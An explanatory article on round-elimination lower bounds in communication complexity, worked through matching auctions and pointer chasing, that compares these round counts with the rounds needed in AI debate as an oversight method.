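# Do round-elimination lower bounds limit how many debate rounds an overseer needs to verify AI outputs?

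## Two kinds of rounds: auctions with private bids and debates before a judge

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check. Two AI systems argue in rounds over which answer to a question is right, and a judge weaker than either of them decides who won. Each round takes time, so anyone using debate for oversight needs to know how many rounds are enough.

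Communication complexity, a branch of theoretical computer science, is the study of how much separate parties must tell one another to settle a question that depends on what each of them knows. One result in the field is that when bidders in an auction know only their own wishes and can send only short messages, no procedure can allocate the items well in just a few rounds. The proofs use round elimination, which removes the rounds of a supposedly fast procedure one at a time until none are left. Does an overseer who relies on debate also need many rounds?

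### Three bidders and three items

The simplest auction for studying this question has n bidders and n items. Each bidder wants one item from a private list and has no preference among the items on it. Dobzinski, Nisan and Oren (2013) introduced this problem in *Economic Efficiency Requires Interaction* to make an old economic argument precise. Friedrich Hayek had argued that the knowledge needed to run an economy is scattered among individuals, and that the choice between markets and central planning depends on which communicates that knowledge better. Dobzinski and his co-authors asked how well a planner can allocate goods after hearing from everyone once, and how much a few more rounds help.

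Suppose three bidders, Ana, Ben and Cleo, are competing for three items, A, B and C. Ana would take any of the items, Ben wants only A, and Cleo wants only B. We can draw this with the bidders in a left column, the items in a right column, and a line from each bidder to every item on that bidder's list. An allocation is a set of lines in which no two share an end, which mathematicians call a matching in a bipartite graph. The best allocation here gives C to Ana, A to Ben and B to Cleo.

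The *welfare* of an allocation is the sum of the values that bidders place on the items they receive. In this auction an item on the list is worth 1 and any other item is worth 0, so welfare is the number of bidders who get something they want. The best allocation has welfare 3. The *approximation ratio* is the best possible welfare divided by the welfare achieved. A ratio of 1 is optimal, and larger ratios are worse. If only two of the three bidders get something they want, the ratio is 3/2.

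Real auctions are often richer than this. In a sale of radio spectrum, a telecom company may want several licences and care a good deal about which ones go together. Theorists then describe each bidder by a valuation v, a function that gives a value v(S) to every bundle S of items, and they sort bidders by the shape of that function:

- A *unit-demand* bidder values a bundle at the value of the best single item in it. Roughgarden (2018), in *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics*, describes such a bidder as one who throws away everything except the favourite. Ana, Ben and Cleo are unit-demand bidders.
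- A *subadditive* bidder never values two bundles more highly together than apart: v(S ∪ T) ≤ v(S) + v(T). This excludes items that are useful only as a set, such as a left and a right shoe.
- An *XOS* bidder has several price lists, adds up the bundle's prices on each list separately, and takes the highest total. A company with two rival business plans, each of which puts its own figure on every licence, would value a bundle this way.

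Every unit-demand valuation is XOS, and every XOS valuation is subadditive, but here the relevant difference is how much information it takes to describe them. Assadi (2017) points out in *Combinatorial Auctions Do Need Modest Interaction* that m numbers are enough to describe a unit-demand valuation over m items, while an XOS or subadditive valuation can take a number of bits exponential in m. Ana's list is even smaller, with only one yes-or-no bit per item.

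### Rounds on a blackboard

Nobody can compute the best allocation from one list alone, so the bidders have to communicate. *Welfare Maximization with Limited Interaction* (Alon, Nisan and colleagues, 2015) uses the *blackboard model*. Each bidder has a *private input*, here the list, that no one else sees. In every round, all bidders write at once on a board that everyone can read. Each message may depend only on the writer's own list, the messages from earlier rounds, and possibly coin flips. The *bandwidth* is the number of bits each bidder may write per round. After the last round, a referee who has no input and has seen only the board announces the allocation.

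Suppose the bandwidth is just enough to name one item. Two rounds might go like this:

| Bidder | Private list | Writes in round 1 | Writes in round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | A, B, C | A | C |
| Ben | A | A | A |
| Cleo | B | B | B |

After round 1 the referee knows that two bidders want A and one wants B. Giving A to Ana and B to Cleo serves two of them. The referee may also guess that the loser of A would accept C, because Alon and colleagues allow wrong pairs in the output and do not count them. But the referee can't tell from the board that Ana would accept another item and Ben would not. In round 2 Ana reads the board, sees that C is the only item nobody has named, and writes C. The referee can now serve all three bidders. The second round helped because Ana's second message depended on what Ben and Cleo had written in the first round.

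A *round* is one step of a protocol in which each party entitled to speak sends one message that may depend on all earlier messages. In the auction, everyone may speak in every round. The problem is hard because messages are limited in length, not because bidders might lie. Roughgarden (2015) notes in *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* that communication lower bounds for auctions hold even when the bidders cooperate fully.

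### Upper bounds, lower bounds and growth

An upper bound on the number of rounds a problem needs comes from analysing a specific protocol. If that protocol finishes in ten rounds, the problem needs at most ten. A lower bound is a proof that every possible protocol, including those nobody has thought of yet, needs at least a certain number of rounds on its worst inputs. A particular auction, like the one in the table, may still finish quickly.

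Upper and lower bounds usually describe growth rather than exact numbers. A quantity is O(f(n)) if, for large n, it is at most some fixed multiple of f(n). It is Ω(f(n)) if, for large n, it is at least some fixed multiple of f(n), and Θ(f(n)) if both hold. So O typically marks an upper bound and Ω a lower one.

*Bipartite Matching with Few Rounds of Demand Queries* (Mehra, Mukhopadhyay and Shah, 2026) studies the same matching problem with a different kind of message, the *demand query*, which gives a bidder a ranking of the items and returns the first one the bidder wants. The paper finds that, with about n queries per round, it takes Θ(log n / log log n) rounds to reach a constant-factor approximation, meaning one whose ratio stays below some fixed number however large the market grows. Braverman and Oshman had already proved the lower bound, Ω(log n / log log n), for the blackboard model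 in 2017.

"Many rounds" here means a number that grows slowly with the size of the market. With logarithms to base 2, log n / log log n is about 4.6 for a million bidders and about 7.5 for a trillion. These figures illustrate the growth rate but don't predict actual round counts, because the notation hides a constant factor. The lower bound matters because it means that no fixed number of rounds is enough for markets of every size.

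### Debate

In the original debate proposal, *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), two AI systems see the same question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. One side's win is the other's loss, so each debater has a reason to expose the other's errors. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debaters follow one line of argument to a point that the judge can settle, so the judge does not have to compare every merit of every destination.

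The tasks that motivate the method are harder than the holiday example. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical AI agent that carries out a whole research project in quantitative social science. The agent makes dozens of small choices, and some could be improper in ways that are hard to notice, such as computing hundreds of subgroup statistics and then building the paper around the most surprising one. Even an expert would struggle to judge the finished work directly, but a second AI system that has gone through the same material can point to the improper step.

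Unlike Ana, Ben and Cleo in the auction, who know different things and want the same outcome, the two debaters both know the question and want opposite outcomes.

Rounds also differ in who may speak. In the holiday debate the speakers alternate, so only one speaks in each round, and a statement with its reply takes two rounds. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), both debaters write at once in every round, and they take turns by alternately sending empty messages. Some authors count a statement and its reply as a single round. These conventions change the count by at most a factor of two. A larger source of confusion is that "debate" in many experiments means a group discussion among models. In *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (2026), for instance, three language models answer a problem five times, each reading the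 others' previous answers before trying again. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) distinguishes such discussion, which often ends in a majority vote, from debate before a judge. Only the latter is a method for overseeing a stronger system with a weaker one.

### Four budgets

Four resources matter when comparing auctions with debates, and a protocol can use very little of one and a great deal of another. Discussions of how long a debate must be often conflate these resources.

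A lower bound on rounds holds only under a cap on message length, and it disappears if the cap is high enough. Assadi observes that the auction has a trivial one-round solution in which every bidder sends their entire private input and the referee computes the result. With a million items, each bidder would send a million bits, whereas naming one item takes about 20. Debates allow a similar tradeoff between rounds and message length. In the formal model of *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), the debaters alternate and each message is a single bit, so a debater needs about a million turns to write out a million-step computation, which would take one turn if the rules allowed long messages.

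The third budget is the judge's attention, counted in *judge queries*. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, a judge query is one bit that the judge reads from the transcript or the input. The definition doesn't limit the number of rounds, and the number of rounds can be very different from the number of queries. In the debate about the million-step computation, the other side points to one faulty step, and the judge needs to read only about 23 bits to decide who is right. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, the scarce resource is human judgment, and a judge query is a question put to a person. Its example is a long legal contract drafted by a language model, where the aim is to show a human rater a small, fixed number of sentences however long the contract is. The auction model has no such budget, and its referee reads the whole board.

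The fourth is the parties' own computation, which communication complexity ignores. Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and colleagues (2026), in *The Communication Complexity of Combinatorial Auctions in Graphs*, ask what bidders can achieve with limited communication even if their computing power is unbounded. This assumption works well for a lower bound, because if bidders with unbounded computing power need several rounds, real ones do too. It is a weakness in debate, because an honest debater who needs exponentially many steps to defend the truth cannot do so in practice. Irving and colleagues also allowed the debaters unlimited computation, and later work on doubly-efficient debate set out to fix this with protocols that require the honest debater to win with a feasible amount of work, even against a dishonest one with unlimited computation.

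### Finding an answer and checking one

Solving a Sudoku can take an hour, but checking a completed grid takes a minute. Complexity theorists use P for the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve quickly, and NP for those where it can quickly check a proposed proof that the answer is yes. No one knows whether the two classes are the same. Irving and colleagues apply a similar distinction to supervising AI. People can demonstrate some behaviours themselves. They can't perform others, such as a simulated robot's backflip, but can recognise whether they are done well. Debate is meant for behaviour that people can neither demonstrate nor reliably judge unless someone points out the flaws.

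The auction shows that checking an allocation can take much less communication than finding one. Suppose an outsider who knows all three lists writes on the board that C goes to Ana, A to Ben and B to Cleo. The bidders don't need to trust the outsider, because each can check the allocation against their own private list and write a single bit, yes or no. One round is enough to settle whether the allocation serves everyone, even with a million bidders, whereas the number of rounds needed to find a good allocation without the outsider grows with the market. Roughgarden's 2015 lectures treat this as a standard variant of the blackboard model, in which an untrusted prover writes a proof on the board and the protocol accepts it only if every player does.

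Some claims are harder to check. In the example, the outsider's allocation serves all three bidders, so no other allocation can serve more. When some bidders go without, the outsider must also prove that no other allocation would have done better. Roughgarden presents a 2002 theorem of Nisan showing that, for k bidders with arbitrary valuations over m items, proving this can require exp(Ω(m/k²)) bits, even with an all-knowing prover at the board. The proof is much easier for unit-demand bidders. If Cleo, like Ben, had wanted only A, the outsider could prove that one of the three must go without by pointing out that two of them would accept only A.

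## How round elimination proves that rounds are needed

Round elimination shows that a few rounds are not enough for the auction. It takes any protocol that uses only a few rounds and removes them one at a time, until the protocol would have to succeed with no communication, which is impossible. The value of a single round is easiest to see in *pointer chasing*, a puzzle that complexity theorists have studied since the early 1980s.

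### Following a trail of pointers

The puzzle consists of k tables, each with m entries numbered from 0 to m − 1. Each entry holds a number, which is the position to look up in the next table. The task is to start at entry 0 of the first table, follow the numbers to the last table, and find out whether the final number is zero. Suppose there are three tables of four entries. Entry 0 of the first table holds 2, entry 2 of the second holds 3, and entry 3 of the third holds 2, so the answer is no. The other nine entries don't affect the answer, but nobody can know which nine those are without following the numbers from the start.

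Now suppose that an algorithm reads the tables in batches. A round here is one batch, and the algorithm has to choose all the entries in a batch before it sees any of them. With k rounds it can simply follow the trail and read k entries. With fewer rounds it must read some entries before it knows whether the trail passes through them. Huseynzade (2025), in *An Exact Rounds-versus-Queries Trade-off for Pointer Chasing*, proved that the best algorithm with d rounds reads exactly (k − d)m + d entries in the worst case. For ten tables of a thousand entries, the formula gives:

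| Rounds | Entries read |
|---|---|
| 10 | 10 |
| 9 | 1,009 |
| 8 | 2,008 |
| 1 | 9,001 |

Each round saved requires 999 extra reads, one less than the number of entries in a table. The nine-round algorithm follows the trail through the first eight tables, reading one entry per round. In its last round it reads the right entry of the ninth table and all of the tenth, because the entry in the ninth determines which entry of the tenth it needs.

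To prove that no algorithm does better, Huseynzade imagines an opponent who fills in the tables while the algorithm is reading them. The opponent puts the number a in entry a, so the trail passes straight through any table that the algorithm has read completely, and the table's contents don't show where the trail entered. If the opponent instead put 0 in every entry off the trail, an algorithm with two tables and one round could read the whole second table, find only zeros, and answer correctly without looking at the first table. That would take m reads, one fewer than the formula gives. Huseynzade's opponent also redirects the trail to a still unread entry whenever the algorithm reaches the next unread entry on it. As a result, each round gets the algorithm past at most one table that it has not read in full, and every other table takes m reads. Lean, a program that checks proofs, has verified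 the formula for every number of rounds.

The puzzle becomes a communication problem when two people each hold one table of n pointers and the trail alternates between the tables. They take turns speaking. For a trail of ten steps through tables of a million entries, ten messages of 20 bits are enough if the person who holds the first pointer starts. *Communication complexity of pointer chasing via the fixed-set lemma* (Viola, 2025) proves that if the other person has to start and the tenth message must still give the answer, any protocol without coin flips needs at least n/8 bits, which here is 125,000 bits instead of 200. The first speaker doesn't know which pointer matters, and a short message cannot describe them all.

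### The two-party lemma

Papadimitriou and Sipser introduced pointer chasing and proved such a gap for trails of two steps, as Fischer, Oshman and colleagues (2025) recount in *Pointer Chasing with Unlimited Interaction*. Others extended it to longer trails. *Rounds in communication complexity revisited* (Nisan and Wigderson, 1993) showed that the gap between k and k − 1 rounds stays exponential even when the two people may flip coins and make occasional errors. Proofs about data structures used similar arguments, but each removed rounds in its own way. In *On Data Structures and Asymmetric Communication Complexity*, Miltersen, Nisan and colleagues (1994) isolated the step these proofs shared and called it the round elimination lemma.

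The lemma applies to any game in which Alice holds an input x, Bob holds an input y, and they take turns speaking to compute some function f(x, y). In a harder version of the game, Alice holds m inputs, x₁ to xₘ, Bob holds y and a number i, and they must compute f(xᵢ, y). Alice speaks first, in far fewer than m bits. Since she doesn't know i, she can't concentrate on xᵢ, and her message reveals very little about a typical input. The players can therefore replace it with a message drawn at random using shared coin flips. By the lemma, if the harder game has such a protocol with t rounds, the original game has one with t − 1 rounds in which Bob starts and which errs only a little more often. This remains true if Bob also receives copies of x₁ to xᵢ₋₁ in the harder game.

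Each application of the lemma removes one round. To remove another, the harder game has to be a larger version of the original. Suppose that in the original game Alice and Bob each hold a number and want to know whether Alice's is greater. In the harder game, Alice might hold the digits 4, 7, 2 and 9, while Bob holds i = 3, the digit 5, and copies of Alice's first two digits. Alice reads her digits as 4729, and Bob forms 4759 from 4, 7, 5 and a final 9. Alice's number is greater than Bob's exactly if her third digit is greater than 5. So a protocol for comparing four-digit numbers also solves the harder game for single digits, and by the lemma there is a protocol for single digits with one round fewer. If the numbers are long enough at the start, this can be repeated until no rounds are left. The players would then have to compare two numbers without communicating, which is impossible.

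How many rounds the argument can eliminate depends on how fast the errors add up. The original lemma guarantees a shorter protocol with an error rate below one third only if the longer one errs less than 0.035% of the time. Sen and Venkatesh, in *Lower bounds for predecessor searching in the cell probe model*, proved a stronger version in which each elimination adds at most ½√(2a ln 2 / m) to the error, where a is the number of bits in Alice's first message and m is the number of inputs. For a 20-bit message and a million inputs, that is about a quarter of a percentage point. They used this lemma to show that comparing two n-bit numbers in t rounds takes Ω(n^(1/t)/t²) bits of communication. A known protocol uses O(n^(1/t) log n) bits, so for any fixed number of rounds the two bounds differ only by a logarithmic factor.

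Researchers in distributed computing use the name "round elimination" for a different technique. In the networks they study, each computer exchanges messages of any length, but only with its neighbours, so information travels one link per round. *Distributed Lower Bounds via Automatic Self-Reduction* (Balliu, d'Amore and Olivetti, 2026) explains that this technique mechanically converts a problem into another that is exactly one round easier, and repeats this until it reaches a problem that should need no rounds but does. Such results don't apply to the auction, where unlimited messages would let the bidders finish in one round.

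### An auction with hidden blocks

The two-party lemma is not enough for the auction either. Removing a round from a two-party protocol still leaves both Alice and Bob, but a small auction has fewer bidders than a large one. A protocol for the large auction therefore can't run in the small one without a way to supply the missing bidders. Alon and colleagues found one. As in the lemma, they hide a small problem inside a large one so that the first round reveals little about it.

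Their proof begins by defining, for each number of rounds r, a way to generate random auctions on which every r-round protocol does badly on average. For r = 0, the auction has ℓ⁵ bidders and ℓ⁵ items, where ℓ is the bandwidth. Each bidder wants exactly one item, no two bidders want the same item, and the pairing is random. The referee has heard nothing from the bidders and can only guess, so on average one bidder gets the item they want.

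The one-round auction contains many copies of this. To keep the numbers readable, let ℓ be 2, although the bound only becomes useful for larger bandwidths. The zero-round auction then has 32 bidders. The one-round auction has 32⁴ groups of 32 bidders, which makes 1,048,576 groups and about 33.5 million bidders. Its items come in blocks of 32, and everyone knows which items belong to the same block. There are 2,048 more blocks than groups. The recipe picks 2,048 blocks at random as *fooling blocks* and gives each group one of the remaining blocks as its *hidden block*. It then writes the bidders' lists:

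- In its hidden block, a group faces a fresh copy of the 32-bidder auction. Each bidder wants one item there, and no two bidders want the same one.
- In every fooling block, each bidder from every group wants one random item, chosen independently of what anyone else wants.

Each bidder ends up with a list of 2,049 items from 2,049 different blocks. Some allocation serves every bidder, because each hidden block contains a suitable item for each bidder in its group. The fooling blocks can't help much, because all the groups share them and they contain only 65,536 items, enough for one bidder in 512. So a referee has to solve most of the hidden auctions to serve a large part of the market.

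The same construction works for more rounds. If the auction for r rounds has N bidders, the auction for r + 1 rounds has N⁴ groups of N bidders and ℓN² fooling blocks, and each hidden block contains a copy of the r-round auction. In the two-round auction, every hidden block therefore contains its own hidden and fooling blocks.

### What the first round can reveal

A bidder cannot tell which of the 2,049 items on their list lies in the hidden block, because every block contributes one item and each item looks random. The difference appears only when someone compares lists. In a hidden block, the 32 bidders of the group want 32 different items and no outsider wants any of them, whereas in a fooling block, bidders from all over the market compete for the same few items.

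After one round of messages, the board may well show which block is hidden. The bidders would then know where to look, but they would still lack information about who wants what inside that block. Similarly, the first read in pointer chasing gives only the next address.

Alon and colleagues measure this with *mutual information*, the average number of bits by which one thing reduces the uncertainty about another. A message of ℓ bits carries at most ℓ bits of information about the bidder's whole list. Since the bidder doesn't know which block is hidden, the message can't favour it. On average the message therefore carries at most ℓ bits divided by the number of blocks on the list. With ℓN² fooling blocks and one hidden block, this is

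ℓ / (ℓN² + 1) < 1/N².

In the example, each bidder's two-bit message reveals less than a thousandth of a bit about the hidden auction.

We can add this up over the N bidders of a group because, once the hidden auction is fixed, the remaining parts of their lists are independent of one another, and so are their messages. Without this independence, two messages could together reveal what neither reveals alone, as a coded text and its key do. In total, the group's messages reveal less than N × 1/N² = 1/N bits about the hidden auction, or less than 1/32 of a bit in the example. Bidders in other groups add nothing, because they know nothing about these 32 bidders' wishes.

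By Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, this small amount of information changes the probability of any event in the hidden auction by at most 1/√N on average. For large N, the hidden auction is therefore almost as random after the first round as it was before.

### Running a large auction inside a small one

Suppose now that someone has a protocol that does well on the large auction in r + 1 rounds. The N bidders of a small auction can use it to do almost as well in r rounds, by pretending to be one group in a large market:

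1. With shared coin flips, they draw a first-round board of the kind that the protocol would produce in a random large auction, together with the positions of the hidden and fooling blocks. Nobody has written anything yet.
2. They take the place of one group, and treat their real lists as that group's wishes in its hidden block.
3. Each bidder privately invents the rest of their own list, the items in the fooling blocks. The invented part has to fit both the bidder's real wishes and the message that stands under the bidder's name on the drawn board.
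4. With shared coin flips again, they invent complete lists for all the other groups, so that these lists fit the board too.

The real bidders then run the protocol from its second round. The invented bidders don't have to send any messages, because everyone knows their lists and can work out what they would write. In the example, 32 real bidders run a protocol designed for 33.5 million bidders.

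The third step is the delicate one, because each bidder must invent the missing items without communicating, or the saved round would be lost. Bidders can do this using only the board and their own real lists, because the recipe chose each bidder's fooling items independently and each first-round message depends only on its writer's list. Without these two features, learning the contents of the board would usually create connections between the lists behind it, and a bidder might have to know the others' real lists to invent the missing items correctly.

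A small inaccuracy remains because the bidders drew the board without regard to their real wishes, whereas a real first round would have revealed a little about those wishes. The probabilities differ by at most 1/√N, so this changes the expected number of served bidders by at most √N out of N.

On the large auction, a protocol with r + 1 rounds can serve at most the share of bidders that r rounds can serve on the small one, plus 1/√N for the inaccuracy, plus the contribution of the fooling items. With no rounds, the referee guesses right for only one bidder in ℓ⁵. The added terms shrink so quickly from one level to the next that their sum stays small. Alon and colleagues conclude by induction that, for every r, an r-round protocol serves at most a fraction 5/ℓ of the bidders in the r-round auction. With a bandwidth of 100 bits, that is at most one bidder in twenty, even though some allocation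 would serve everyone.

The auction must grow quickly with each round because the construction needs ℓN² fooling blocks to keep the leaked information small. The small auction has at most N² items, so these blocks may contain up to ℓN⁴ items, and a referee could use them to serve that many bidders. The large auction must have many more bidders than that, and N⁵ is enough. Each additional round therefore raises the number of bidders to the fifth power. Starting from ℓ⁵, the auction for r rounds has n = ℓ^(5^(r+1)) bidders. With a bandwidth of ℓ = 10 bits, the construction uses 10⁵ bidders for zero rounds, 10²⁵ for one and 10¹²⁵ for two.

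No real market is that large, so the theorem matters for its growth rate. The formula implies that the number of rounds the proof rules out grows like log log n, more slowly than the log n / log log n bound that Braverman and Oshman proved two years later. For subadditive bidders, Assadi avoided such rapid growth in market size by letting the small auctions overlap. The construction packs exponentially many of them into one large auction, using sets of items with small intersections so that the auctions hardly interfere with one another.

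### Where the proof uses its assumptions

Private lists, simultaneous messages and limited bandwidth each enter the proof at particular lines. The table shows where, and what goes wrong without them.

| Line of the proof | Assumption | Without the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| A bidder's own input gives no clue to which block is hidden | Private lists | A bidder who sees other lists can spot the block in which nobody competes |
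| Other groups' messages carry no information about this group's hidden auction | Private lists | Millions of outsiders could describe the hidden auction on the board |
| A bidder's first message is independent of the hidden block's position | Everyone writes at once | A bidder who has read earlier messages may know which block to describe |
| Each bidder can invent the missing items alone | Private lists, and everyone writes at once | The invented lists depend on one another, and fitting them together takes communication |
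| A message carries at most ℓ bits | Limited bandwidth | Each bidder sends the whole list in one round |

Alon and colleagues point to the third line themselves. All of a group's messages together may nearly determine which block is hidden. The proof works only because each bidder writes without seeing the others' messages.

The private lists matter just as much for the comparison with debate, where both sides see the same question. In *Rounds vs Communication Tradeoffs for Maximal Independent Sets*, Assadi, Kol and Zhang (2022) studied inputs that are only slightly less private. In their model, each item also has a player, who knows which bidders want it, so exactly two players know about each wish. This makes the one-round auction described above easy. Each item in a hidden block has only one interested bidder, so the item's player can name that bidder in the first round, and the referee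 can serve everyone.

This sharing can reduce the number of rounds needed in a related problem, finding a spanning forest. A spanning forest is a set of links, without loops, that connects everything in a network that can be connected. Braverman and Oshman's nearly logarithmic lower bound on rounds also applies to this problem if only the player at one end of each link knows about it, but one round with O(log³ n) bits per player is enough if the players at both ends know.

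For matching, however, sharing does not remove the need for rounds. Assadi and colleagues redesigned the hard auction and proved that Ω(log log n) rounds are still necessary when each player's messages are polylogarithmic in length, meaning at most a fixed power of log n. They also had to change how the small auction's players supply the missing ones. The players now invent only the missing players' messages, one round at a time, without ever deciding what those players know. They can no longer invent complete inputs, because an invented player's input would have to agree with wishes that the real players had filled in privately.

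The new proof also has to handle a new kind of leak. For example, suppose each player posts a single bit, the parity of some of its links (whether their number is odd or even). When someone combines the right bits, the links outside a hidden problem cancel out, leaving the parity of the links inside it. This reveals a full bit about that hidden problem, far more than the private-list argument allows. The new proof shows that the extra players' messages are too short in total to do this for many hidden problems at once, so it bounds the average leak per hidden problem instead of the leak for each one.

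### Stronger methods for pointer chasing

Round elimination often gives weaker bounds than it could, and recent work on two-party pointer chasing has reduced this loss. The usual proof keeps track of the messages sent so far and the pointers already found. Recording k pointers takes k log n bits, which the proof has to subtract at the end. For protocols with coin flips and one round too few, the best bound from this method was Yehudayoff's Ω(n/k − k log n). With a million pointers (n) and a trail of 1,000 steps (k), n/k is 1,000 and k log n is about 20,000, so the bound is negative and therefore trivial.

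Mao, Yang and Zhang (2024) improved this to Ω(n/k + k) in *Gadgetless Lifting Beats Round Elimination*. They begin with simple protocols, in which all the useful information the players share is about the values of particular pointers. They then show that these protocols can simulate any other protocol for the problem, so a lower bound for the simple ones applies to all of them. Their approach also avoids Pinsker's inequality, which introduces a square root that weakens many older bounds and turned 1/N into 1/√N in the auction proof. They think the method extends to more than two parties with private inputs, and that it might help solve other problems, such as bipartite matching.

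They also conjectured that, for long trails, the factor of log n could be removed from an old protocol of Nisan and Wigderson, which sends O((n/k + k) log n) bits. Fischer and colleagues disproved this for trails much longer than √n steps by showing that any protocol needs Ω(k log(n/k)) bits, however many rounds it uses. So even with unlimited rounds, there is little room to improve on following the trail step by step, which takes about k log n bits.

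Viola's bound of n/8 bits for protocols without coin flips has no subtracted term either, but its proof still removes one round at a time. The proof keeps only the tables that produce the most likely first message. If this makes some pointer too predictable, it fixes that pointer at its most likely value, and repeats this until all the remaining pointers are hard to guess. If the message is short, few pointers are fixed, so the trail probably continues through one that isn't. The other player then faces the same problem with one fewer step and one fewer round.

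## How much welfare each extra auction round buys

For a million bidders who each want one item, a simple algorithm guarantees an approximation ratio of about 1,000 with one round, 100 with two rounds and 32 with three. Each further round improves the ratio by less than the one before.

### Naming a random item

Dobzinski and colleagues designed the algorithm. Every round has the same steps:

1. Each bidder without an item picks a random item from their list among those still free, and writes its name on the board. All bidders write at once.
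2. The referee goes through these bidders in a fixed order and gives each of them the item they named, unless someone earlier in the order has just taken it.
3. Everyone works out from the board which items are still free.

With a million items, each message takes 20 bits. After r rounds, the expected ratio is O(n^(1/(r+1))).

The market that Dobzinski and his co-authors used to study one-round protocols shows why a second round can help so much. Of a million items, 2,000 are popular. Each of the million bidders has a list of 1,000 random popular items and one random item from the rest, and can't tell which one is the exception. In the first round, each bidder has a 1 in 1,001 chance of naming the exception, so about 1,000 bidders name theirs and all the others compete for the 2,000 popular items. The referee can serve about 3,000 bidders, although the best allocation serves more than 600,000.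 In the second round, the popular items are gone, so each remaining bidder names the one free item left on their list, if there is one, and the total rises above 600,000.

The one-round result is poor, but Dobzinski and his co-authors proved that no protocol with one round of short messages can bring the ratio much below √n. Their algorithm is therefore essentially optimal for a single round.

The case of two rounds and a million bidders, for which the general formula gives 100, shows where the formula comes from. Some of the items on a bidder's list that were free at the start of a round may be gone by the bidder's turn. If at least 1% of those items are left, the bidder has at least a 1% chance of getting one. Suppose first that half of the bidders in the best allocation get such a chance in some round. Then on average at least one in 200 of the bidders in that allocation gets an item.

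Otherwise, at least half of these bidders lose more than 99% of their free items in every round in which they don't get an item. If one of them still has a free item after two such rounds, that bidder must have started with at least 10,000, and nearly all of these went to other bidders. The algorithm has then served almost 10,000 bidders, which is about 1% of the maximum. If none of these bidders has a free item left, every item that the best allocation would have given them is taken, and the algorithm has served a constant share of the maximum.

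Mehra and colleagues showed that the same algorithm does better than this proof suggests, with a ratio of O(n^(1/(r+1))/r). The older proof relies on one good round per bidder, while theirs adds up a bidder's chances of getting an item over all rounds. Suppose a bidder ends with nothing although an item on their list is still free. In each round, their chance was the fraction of the listed items free at the start of the round that were still free at their turn. If the algorithm served X bidders in total, at most X items disappeared from the list and at least one remained, so the product of these fractions is at least 1/(X + 1). Numbers with a given product have the smallest sum when they are all equal, so the bidder's chances add up to at least r/(X + 1)^(1/r). For ten rounds and a million bidders, this is about 2.5. Averaged over the coin flips, the chances of all bidders add up to the number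 of bidders served, so only a limited number of bidders can end with nothing while an item on their list is still free.

This argument also gives a guarantee with explicit constants. If the best allocation serves M bidders, the algorithm serves at least M / (2 + (M + 1)^(1/r)/r) on average after r rounds. For M = 1,000,000, the best allocation serves at most about 35 times as many bidders as the algorithm's average after three rounds, 5.2 times as many after five and 2.4 times as many after ten.

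More rounds can't bring this guarantee below 2, because the algorithm never takes an item back. If Ana, who would accept anything, takes the only item Ben wants, Ben gets nothing. Dobzinski and his co-authors fix this with a second algorithm that uses prices. Every item starts at a price of 0, and each bidder without an item names a random one among the cheapest on their list. When a bidder wins an item, its price rises by a small step δ, and its previous holder has to choose again. Ben can now take the item from Ana, who moves on to a cheaper one. This auction reaches a ratio of 1 + δ in O(log n / δ²) rounds. For a million bidders and δ = 0.1, log n / δ² is about 2,000. In the classical version, where bidders take turns, the number of steps can grow in proportion to n/δ, which is ten million in this example.

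### What the lower bounds rule out

The next table compares the first algorithm with two lower bounds for a million bidders. Each entry is an approximation ratio without its constant factor.

| Rounds | Algorithm, 2013 analysis: n^(1/(r+1)) | Algorithm, 2026 analysis: n^(1/(r+1))/r | Lower bound for demand queries: n^(1/(2r))/r | Lower bound for the blackboard: n^(1/5^(r+1)) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
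| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 100 | 50 | 16 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 32 | 11 | 3.3 | 1.02 |
| 4 | 16 | 4.0 | 1.4 | 1.004 |
| 5 | 10 | 2.0 | below 1 | 1.001 |

The last column shows the bound from the theorem of Alon and colleagues. The theorem rules out almost nothing at this size because its hard markets grow so quickly. The older bound of about √n is far stronger for one round. The newer theorem was important because it was the first to cover any number of rounds.

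*A Rounds vs. Communication Tradeoff for Multi-Party Set Disjointness* (Braverman and Oshman, 2017) proves a stronger bound for the blackboard. It limits the total number of bits instead of each bidder's bandwidth, so it also covers protocols in which a few bidders write very long messages. With r rounds, the bidders together need Ω(n^(1+1/r)/r⁴) bits, an average of Ω(n^(1/r)/r⁴) per bidder. If the average message length is polylogarithmic, this gives the earlier bound of Ω(log n / log log n) rounds. For a million bidders, ignoring constant factors, the bound is only about 62 bits per bidder with two rounds and about one bit with three.

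Braverman and Oshman introduce the result as a bound for any constant ratio, but their formal theorem covers only protocols that come within a small constant fraction of the optimum. So the theorem doesn't settle how many rounds it takes to reach a ratio of 2 or 10 on the blackboard. Mehra and colleagues believe the proof could be extended to much larger ratios, with significant technical changes.

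For demand queries, Mehra and her co-authors proved a bound for every number of rounds, with a budget of about n queries per round. Their hard market hides the useful items behind layers of more popular ones. For three rounds and a million bidders, it looks like this:

| Layer | Items | Bidders who want each item |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | All 1,000,000 |
| 1 | 100,000 | About 10,000 |
| 2 | 100,000 | About 100 |
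| 3 | 700,000 | About 1 |

A typical list has 100,000 items from layer 0, about 1,000 from layer 1, about ten from layer 2 and at most one or two from layer 3. Nobody knows which item belongs to which layer, so a bidder who names a random item almost always names one from layer 0. Once the layer 0 items are gone, most bidders name items from layer 1, and in the third round most name items from layer 2. Only in a fourth round would most of them reach layer 3, which contains most of the items. Cleverer rankings don't help much, because any item that no bidder has named yet may still belong to the most popular layer left. A query therefore usually hits an item from that layer before it gets far down the ranking.

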